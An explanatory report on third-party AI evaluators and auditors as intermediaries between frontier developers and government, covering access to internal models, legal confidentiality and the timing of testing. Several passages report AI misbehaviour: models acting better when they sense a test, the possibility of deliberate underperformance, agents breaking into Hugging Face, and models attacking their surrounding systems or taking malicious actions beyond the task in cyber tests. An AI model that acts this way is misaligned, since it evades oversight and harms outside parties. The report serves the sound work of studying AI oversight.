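# Independent evaluators and auditors as intermediaries between AI companies and government

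## Unreleased AI models and the organisations that examine them

Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable in existence, often use a new model internally well before customers can, and they never release some models. Outsiders know little about these internal models beyond what the developers tell them. Third-party evaluators and auditors are organisations, separate from both the developer and the state, that test models or check a company's safety practices. One proposal would make them intermediaries between the companies and government. They would examine internal models and report what officials need to know, so that officials would not have to examine the models themselves.

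The proposal gained political weight in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The promise was voluntary, and the accord signalled that no government regulation would follow for now.

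### Why a company's strongest model is often out of sight

In early November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three recent models that it had not released. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, had spent 11 weeks studying the company's research and development, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for the model codenamed Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's work, Luisa Rodriguez describes three internal models as better than any that the public has seen. Other developers also have unreleased models, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave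 METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Part of the delay is ordinary caution, as developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies can meanwhile use their most capable systems to speed up AI research and improve training, so decisions that no outsider can examine shape which products appear later, and when. Secrecy also reduces the pressure to fix faults, because companies often respond to public criticism and outsiders cannot criticise a model they cannot see.

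A government has a more specific reason to want early knowledge. If a model does a large share of the coding and experiments for its successor, the successor arrives sooner. The successor then does more of the work on the next model, which arrives sooner still. Rodriguez adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Much of this could happen inside one company without a product launch to alert anyone outside it.

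METR's November findings suggest that an early form of the process has begun. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks, or standard tests, have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess for overall progress is also about double the earlier rate, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Human researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants. Readers must take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmarks also cover the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

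Still, the public record alone would have been a poor guide to the rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. That argument is hard to defend given the internal models' scores.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and audits

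Developers save copies of a frontier model, called checkpoints, during training. With several checkpoints, an outsider can test a model before it is finished and look for the stage at which a behaviour first appeared. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving third-party assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

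An evaluation is usually a test in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure a capability such as hacking, while others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying. People also use the word for an assessment of a company's safety procedures. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of the test. This matters to governments because a reassuring test result is only weak evidence of how a model behaves in daily use inside the company.

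In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An evaluator can report only that a model is good at breaking into computers, while an auditor would also check whether the company had taken the precautions it promised for such a model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its internal models, since a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer.

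METR's examination of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to this definition. METR compared one section of the report with a private version and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Terms in the field are loose. METR calls this work a review, while OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for evaluations that confirm or add evidence to safety claims.

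An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the more familiar arrangement, in which an outside researcher tests a model before release and reports how it performed. An embedded team could also follow the model's development and examine the decisions behind its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to bring in such teams, but the word "embedded" does not specify how much a team may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

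### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It tests what AI models can do on their own, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour and builds tools for others to study it. It is to assess whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviours such as deception. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

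AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is also a nonprofit. It focuses mainly on how auditing should work, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, which is when a model covertly tries to work against its developer's intentions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) groups Apollo with METR and Transluce in a field made up mostly of nonprofits, though Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

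Two of the evaluators are businesses. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for their findings is OpenAI's research staff. That makes Goodfire an odd fit as an intermediary, although it also plans to publish. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work.

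The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the US Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two ran their first joint test in 2024, on the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had not yet released, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

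### Three routes to government

A government can learn about an internal model by having officials examine it, by getting a report from the company, or by getting a report from an intermediary that has examined it. To compare these routes, suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and keeps it for its own use. By May, the company's research is moving twice as fast as it did before the model, and managers expect the next model to speed it up further.

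The doubling is invented, but it matches a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

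**Officials examine the model.** CAISI or UK AISI would test the March model and inform ministers or department heads. They need the developer's consent to begin. The US institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Officials have sometimes seen unfinished models, including early versions of o3. But if testing is tied to a launch, nobody has a reason to call them in for a model with no launch date. UK AISI has described a better schedule, which would include tests whenever a model in training exceeds the previous best.

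Even with access to the model, officials might miss the doubling in research speed. They could establish that the model writes excellent code, but METR's team drew on Anthropic's internal test scores, data about training and interviews with staff to learn that research had sped up. Testing the model alone supplies none of these. If the officials did find out in May, they could warn their government and press the company to slow down, but a voluntary testing agreement gives them no power to order a halt.

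An AI company can report on its own unreleased models. Its researchers are the first to notice a change in a model, and its executives decide how to describe it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such reports cover a model's capabilities, its use inside the company, the safety measures around it and the governance of decisions about it. This framework could serve for public documents and for the private periodic reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI call for. A regulator could then learn about an unreleased model without sending anyone to inspect it.

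Much depends on how the company judges its own case. It might measure the speed-up at 1.7 times and sincerely report that it has not reached the line. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models shows that two groups with access to private data can differ on such a point. A company might also class the model as research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says the border between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, which can leave a working internal system outside the rules altogether. The executives are best placed to stop the model's use, but they also have the strongest commercial reason to continue. Crossing a company's own threshold does not necessarily mean a halt, either. Rodriguez explains that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely.

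An intermediary can examine a developer's work from the inside and report what it finds. For example, a team embedded at the company might see internal scores, interview researchers and conclude that their work has doubled in pace. Apollo Research argues that a third party can review sensitive internal information and report only the conclusion, which gives the developer credibility without revealing its methods. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

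Who learns of the doubling then depends on the contract. Under terms like those METR has at Anthropic, the team could publish its main conclusion, and officials would read it when the public did, probably with much of the evidence missing. Under Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, the team could not publish results about an internal-only model. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms Transluce has listed include no government recipient. The evaluators could not switch the model off in either case. They could alert people who might act, usually starting with people inside the company.

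An intermediary's usefulness to a government therefore depends on whether it gains access to a developer sooner than officials do, and on what it may pass on and to whom. It also depends on whether its ties to the companies that select it and control its access compromise what it reports.

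## Reasons to use independent evaluators rather than officials

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest statement of the case for intermediaries, Brundage and colleagues argue that officials cannot learn enough about companies' internal models from public transparency alone, so someone has to examine them from inside. Some facts about safety and security should stay confidential, and many others need an expert to interpret them. A company that published exactly how its model might help someone make a biological weapon would be helping that person. A company that decides what to publish is also still checking its own work.

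Public information about AI systems may become less useful. Companies may publish less about their systems to avoid informing criminals and hostile states. When several models interact, people will find it harder to tell from the final answer how the system reached it. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test.

This shows that some outsider should see private material, but that outsider could be a civil servant with security clearance. The case for using evaluators instead depends on claims that they can recruit specialists more easily, change their methods faster, compare companies and publish their findings, or that companies will show them more than they would show officials. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, whose field would grow under the proposal, so these claims are worth checking against other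 evidence.

### Staff, methods and comparisons

Brundage and colleagues say that most governments have trouble building and keeping enough technical expertise. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is sceptical of the reliance on private assessors in OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, but agrees about the shortage. The relevant expertise barely exists outside the frontier developers. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the cost of scarce staff to limit CAISI more than the cost of computing. Special hiring powers would let CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap.

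Britain has partly worked around the difficulty of hiring specialists into government. The Civil Service Commission's *supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot that made exceptions to the usual appointment process for UK AISI. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, credits the pilot with bringing in world-class specialists, and the commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. Evaluators also have money problems, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model. Evaluators probably have a hiring advantage over the civil service, but they have none over the companies they examine.

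One argument for independent evaluators is speed, because models change quickly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, discusses models that behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. An examiner using older methods could have thought the model better behaved than it was.

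The argument that independent evaluators are faster than officials seems to apply more to regulators who write rules than to officials who run tests. A US agency that revises binding rules has to consult the public and give reasons, as Khan points out, but a government laboratory can change an experiment without a public consultation. UK AISI was, by its own description, set up "like a startup in the government".

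Evaluators who work with several companies can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to notice patterns that no single company would see, and to help other developers adopt safeguards that have worked at one. But government testers can make comparisons too. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Any comparison is weaker if some companies stay out. Careful companies then undergo scrutiny while the public remains exposed to those that avoid it, and only a state can make every company take part.

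### Whether companies fear showing the state

The most distinctive argument for using independent evaluators is that companies will be more open with people who cannot fine them, seize their technology, award them contracts or use their secrets in a political fight. A company may worry that officials will let its secrets out or, separately, that they will act on what they learn.

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a rival or a reporter might try to obtain whatever a company had shown CAISI. The Act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, courts had for decades treated information as confidential if disclosing it would probably substantially harm the supplier's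 competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future.

The Supreme Court replaced that test in 2019 in a case over a request for data on food-stamp spending at individual grocery shops. The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The ruling, quoted in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, held that information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Such a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Logan (2020), in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, concluded that the decision upended forty years of precedent and probably made confidentiality much easier to establish. The Congressional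 Research Service said in *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) that the decision might make some businesses more willing to share information.

Suppose a company gives CAISI its internal test scores for an unreleased model. The company has always kept such scores private, and CAISI can promise to do the same. If the scores count as commercial information, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would very probably protect them from disclosure. Protection is less certain for results that CAISI produces itself, because the exemption is for information obtained from a person. The Act applies to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover an independent evaluator's own files. But if the evaluator sends CAISI a report, members of the public can request that copy, and its protection again depends on Exemption 4.

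So the law already addresses much of the fear about leaks to competitors. Companies also already give the state some access. The Decoder reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards for testing. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Brundage and colleagues themselves note that some of the deeper access available by December 2025, including to chains of thought and internal documents, came through work with government institutes. But these arrangements mostly concern tests before a public release. A company might let officials test a model's hacking ability and still be reluctant to hand over records of how fast its research was moving.

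Exemption 4 offers no protection against the other fear, which is what officials might do with the information. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that an agency should be able to penalise companies, but lists limits on that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and to treat equally capable models alike. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The worry is plausible. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff of CAISI, which now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, are reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

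Companies can also be wary of what evaluators hear, even though evaluators lack legal power. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### What officials have that evaluators lack

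An independent evaluator needs a company's permission to come in, whereas a legislature can give officials the right to enter and demand documents. This is a power governments could use rather than one they use now, since CAISI's current testing agreements are voluntary. Still, if a company stopped cooperating, a government could change the law, while an evaluator could only complain or leave.

Officials also have access to classified knowledge, which matters most clearly for nuclear weapons. An examiner who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer would work, and governments keep that information secret. A specialist with security clearance could judge whether the answer was useful, while a private team without clearance might only be able to record that it was long and confident. Governments do give clearances to contractors, so an independent evaluator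 could in principle join this work, but it could then publish little of what it found.

OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces, says that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, its expertise in defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or its secure computing. Khan takes this as a reason for the government to do the evaluating. But CAISI's staff would need clearances, and other agencies would need a way to feed secret data into its tests. Khan says those arrangements do not yet exist in usable form and may be harder to create than the intelligence was to gather.

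Older industries provide some evidence on how to divide auditing work between public bodies and private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes for high-risk products and services. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the auditors. Across the regimes, public bodies did more where possible harm to third parties was severe, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive.

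Frontier AI has all four features, so the comparison weakens the case for private auditing. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments would struggle partly because the work requires sustained access to private company data. In the cases that Stein and colleagues examined, governments tended to be more involved when information was sensitive. Their study describes how the regimes divide the work but does not measure which division is most effective. For AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that look inside the model. They suggest that private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's outputs. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

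Governments usually certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. Officials could perhaps start sooner than a new industry of assessors, and they would not take fees from the companies they examined. Khan allows that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, which would make a mix of public and private testing reasonable.

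Someone may eventually have to decide whether a company can continue. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, while OpenAI's blueprint would only let CAISI recommend changes. Neither proposal would give an evaluator the final decision. Giving one that power would be hard to justify, because voters can remove a government but have no say over METR's board.

The chain of command that makes officials accountable also lets politicians pressure them. Reporting to the White House could mean democratic control or political interference, depending on what the White House does with the reports. Brundage and colleagues want to limit this danger by spreading oversight among institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. This is a good reason to use evaluators alongside officials, but a weaker reason to replace officials with them.

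### Auditing without agreed standards

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is not yet developed enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". This is a problem for both evaluators and officials. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that humans lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. An accountant can audit a company's accounts because there are rules about what belongs in them, but companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. A good score on a test of a model's intentions may only show that training taught it to do well on that sort of test. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce much more powerful systems.

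Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more for systems of several interacting models than for a single model.

Nobody can show that a model would never resist human control, and moving the examiner from a nonprofit to a ministry would not supply the missing methods. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised or restricted access to a model's files. But an official could mistake a favourable audit of these practices for proof that the model would stay under human control.

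Cotra thinks that evaluators should produce evidence without certifying that anything is safe. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the data as possible, so that readers could reach their own conclusions. Publication could also let companies learn enough about one another's methods to copy them, which is difficult in private because sharing details with a competitor raises social and legal problems. Scientists who do not profit from faster AI development could join the debate about standards, and readers could see which evaluators were doing careful work and which were too friendly to the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, similarly calls for embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

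This is in tension with the original case for auditing. Brundage and colleagues start from the need to keep some information confidential, so the public must rely on the auditor's judgement. Cotra wants to reduce that reliance. Neither aim can be fully met, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report showed, and Cotra accepts that there will be redactions and gaps. For example, METR's report on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but left out the instructions and code that the investigators used.

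Even incomplete evidence would help an official more than a verdict alone, because the official could see how much of the conclusion depended on judgement. Evaluators may also be better placed than officials to publish that evidence, since a government that wins a company's trust by promising privacy limits what it can show outside scientists.

### Designs that combine evaluators and officials

A government can use both officials and independent evaluators. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly provides training data, to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says that the government helps to create the tests and outside organisations run them. This would spare the government the cost of building and staffing a large testing operation. But companies could choose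 whether to share their results with the institute, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* explains, and could therefore withhold bad ones.

OpenAI's blueprint would close that gap. CAISI would certify private assessors, who would periodically examine the most capable developers and give CAISI their findings. The assessments would cover powerful internal models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, so an assessor could report a doubling in research speed even if the company had no launch planned. CAISI could then combine the finding with what the intelligence agencies knew. Khan's main doubt is about who would shape the measurements, because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their data. Officials might receive regular reports and still see the problem largely as the industry measured it.

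Other proposals focus on the evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", with governments setting minimum standards, punishing negligent auditors and creating a body to audit the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies they assess. These measures could make evaluators' reports more trustworthy, but officials would still need a right to receive them.

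Anthropic's framework more directly addresses the fear of political interference. An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, question its staff, examine its most capable models and publish a review. For certain violations, a government agency could fine the company or ban it from deploying further models. In one version, the agency could act only if there were a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation, or if the company or the evaluator found that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of the risk would not be sufficient grounds.

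That would make it harder for officials to invent a reason to punish a company they disliked. It would also leave a crucial judgement to the company and its evaluator. If an intelligence agency learned of a danger that both had missed, officials might have no listed violation to act on. Anthropic says government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace the independent ones.

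## How early evaluators get access compared with governments

As far as public dates show, neither private evaluators nor government testers have regularly been the first outsiders to see a new AI model. Companies usually say that an outside organisation tested a model, but not when the testing began. It is clearer that outside access has expanded. In 2023 and 2024, outsiders tested only a few models, shortly before release. By early 2026, METR had examined the most capable internal models at four companies, whether or not those companies planned to release them.

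### Pre-release testing from 2023 to 2025

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before the companies released them. The earliest entry in METR's list of evaluations, "GPT-4 and Claude", is dated 17 March 2023. The next, for GPT-4o, is dated 7 August 2024, almost 17 months later.

Other evaluators were not getting early access either. In 2024, the clearest recent case of a company sharing an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator was Google DeepMind giving UK AISI minimal access. Google also gave several outside groups a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. The groups could turn its safety filters down or off. Some worked on it full-time, and others one to three days a week.

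Companies employed red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but each typically had around ten hours, which is enough to find some weaknesses. An evaluation organisation, by contrast, may spend thousands of hours building a set of tests, and it needs a stable connection to the model to run them.

Companies said early access was hard to arrange. Anthropic reported that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The difficulty was probably real while companies were rebuilding their systems, but it is a weak explanation for withholding a model that many employees could already use. One suggestion at the time was to give at least one person at METR access to a model once ten people at the company could use it. Because this rule depended on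 internal use, a company could not have avoided it by postponing a launch.

Pre-release testing became more common afterwards. The US and British institutes carried out their first joint test in 2024. METR lists evaluations done in partnership with developers for o1-preview in September 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November (METR, 2025). METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. Evaluators can do this with any public model, but too late to warn of problems before release.

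### A few days with a nearly finished model

Much of the testing in 2026 still happened at the end of development. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought.

Apollo Research had little time to test GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as having "Critical" cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested a near-final version for three days, and on two of those days it could run tests at high volume with the chain of thought visible. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because the testing period was short.

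Government testers were short of time too. UK AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, but could not complete the tests of long tasks in which the model uses tools. It said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a few days can run tests it has already built, while one with several weeks can also design new tests for the model, fix those that fail and investigate odd results. Company staff have to support the evaluators, and the company may have to delay a product.

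Late testing also leaves outsiders behind the company's current work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it improved security. It restarted a large one on 28 August, six days before it published the outside test results with Astra on 3 September.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before making them widely available to its own staff. OpenAI could bring in outside evaluators earlier, at this stage, before a model has done much work inside the company.

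### Access without a release

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested a schedule that wasn't tied to model launches. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

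Around that time, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The write-up (METR, 2026) appeared on 26 March. An Anthropic employee had initiated the project separately from the four-company assessment. At least one outsider was therefore working inside a developer months before any chief executive promised to embed evaluators.

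In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. METR already had another assessment in progress by then; its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

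An embedded team that is present when a model finishes training can start work sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for a new contract or a launch date. But a team that stays for six weeks, as Transluce's was due to at OpenAI, could miss a model that finishes training after it leaves. The companies' promises also concerned private organisations and gave government officials no equivalent place. If companies keep those promises, private evaluators could regularly learn about internal models before governments do. In autumn 2026, it was too early to tell whether that would happen.

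### Apollo's case against waiting for the final checkpoint

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their ability to exploit software. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the failures behind the breach, because those failures arose earlier in development.

A developer runs a model many times in training and internal tests before finishing it, so the model can do damage before an evaluator waiting for the final version has seen it. Testing the final checkpoint shows how the model behaves, but not how it came to behave that way. To find that out, an investigator might compare earlier checkpoints and look at which actions training rewarded.

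OpenAI's response to the breach supports much of Apollo's case. The company paused certain training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its training systems, expanded monitoring and changed its alignment training. Someone with only ordinary interface access to a finished model could not have inspected most of these things. OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, a test of the product with its safeguards on could have looked reassuring despite the danger inside the company.

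The argument is weaker for the model's own tendency to break rules. After the breach, OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in the same cyber test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests. Sol was finished by then, so testing a finished model can reveal this kind of behaviour. But the evaluator has to think of the right test, and OpenAI designed this one with the breach already in mind.

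Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading result. Astra never took the bait in OpenAI's test. But when UK AISI put it in simulated cyber challenges that seemed to have internet access, it took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 samples where the instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet. Both tests came late, and studying the model's training for longer might have helped explain the difference.

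Apollo Research wants third parties to assess training runs as well as the resulting models. It accepts that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider can feasibly learn. But it argues that recognising the early signs of scheming takes skills that developers do not need for building products, and that a specialist organisation could gather those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this only works if such assessments become normal across the industry, because a single cooperative company would not give the specialists enough to compare.

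Government testers could follow a similar schedule. Besides testing models in training that beat the previous best, UK AISI has suggested new tests when a company significantly changes a system already in use, for example by connecting it to new tools or letting it handle longer documents. Advances by other researchers could also prompt a test, since a new technique can draw abilities out of an old model.

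### Who got in first in 2026

The table gives what is public about three prominent models. "Unknown" means that no start date is public, even where testing certainly took place.

| Model | Private evaluator's access began | CAISI or UK AISI access began | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown; UK AISI published cyber results on 13 April 2026 | No general release of the Preview |
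| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown; METR published on 26 June 2026 | Unknown | Limited release by 26 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown; Apollo had three days before release | Unknown; UK AISI tested it before release | 3 September 2026 |

These dates do not show that either group regularly gets access first. For Astra, private evaluators and UK AISI had both finished at least some of their tests by release day, but either could have started first. For Mythos Preview, the only firm date is when UK AISI published its cyber evaluation. METR had seen Anthropic's most capable internal models by mid-March, but it did not name them in its summary of that exercise.

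It is particularly hard to establish when the US government gets access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a classified benchmarking process determines which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, usually followed by a public release. Fortune (2026) describes the 30 days more loosely, as early access before a broader release. Under either description, the order lets officials use a model before customers do, but it does not establish whether they get access before or after an evaluator working inside the company.

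By the first week of August, officials had briefed selected companies on the review. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the companies still did not know how long the review would take or who would see their models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and a White House official said the company had told the administration about its plan to delay the release. The government therefore knew of a possible problem at least 27 days before Astra came out, but it is not public when officials could test the model.

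Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews. Publishing the first and last days of a test would be an easy improvement, because a company or an agency could do so without exposing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker.

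Access also differs between governments. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, while the European Commission met Anthropic at least three times without getting access, according to a New York Times report cited by R&D World. Even if UK AISI had received the model before every private evaluator, that would not show that governments in general get access first.

### The delay between finding and publication

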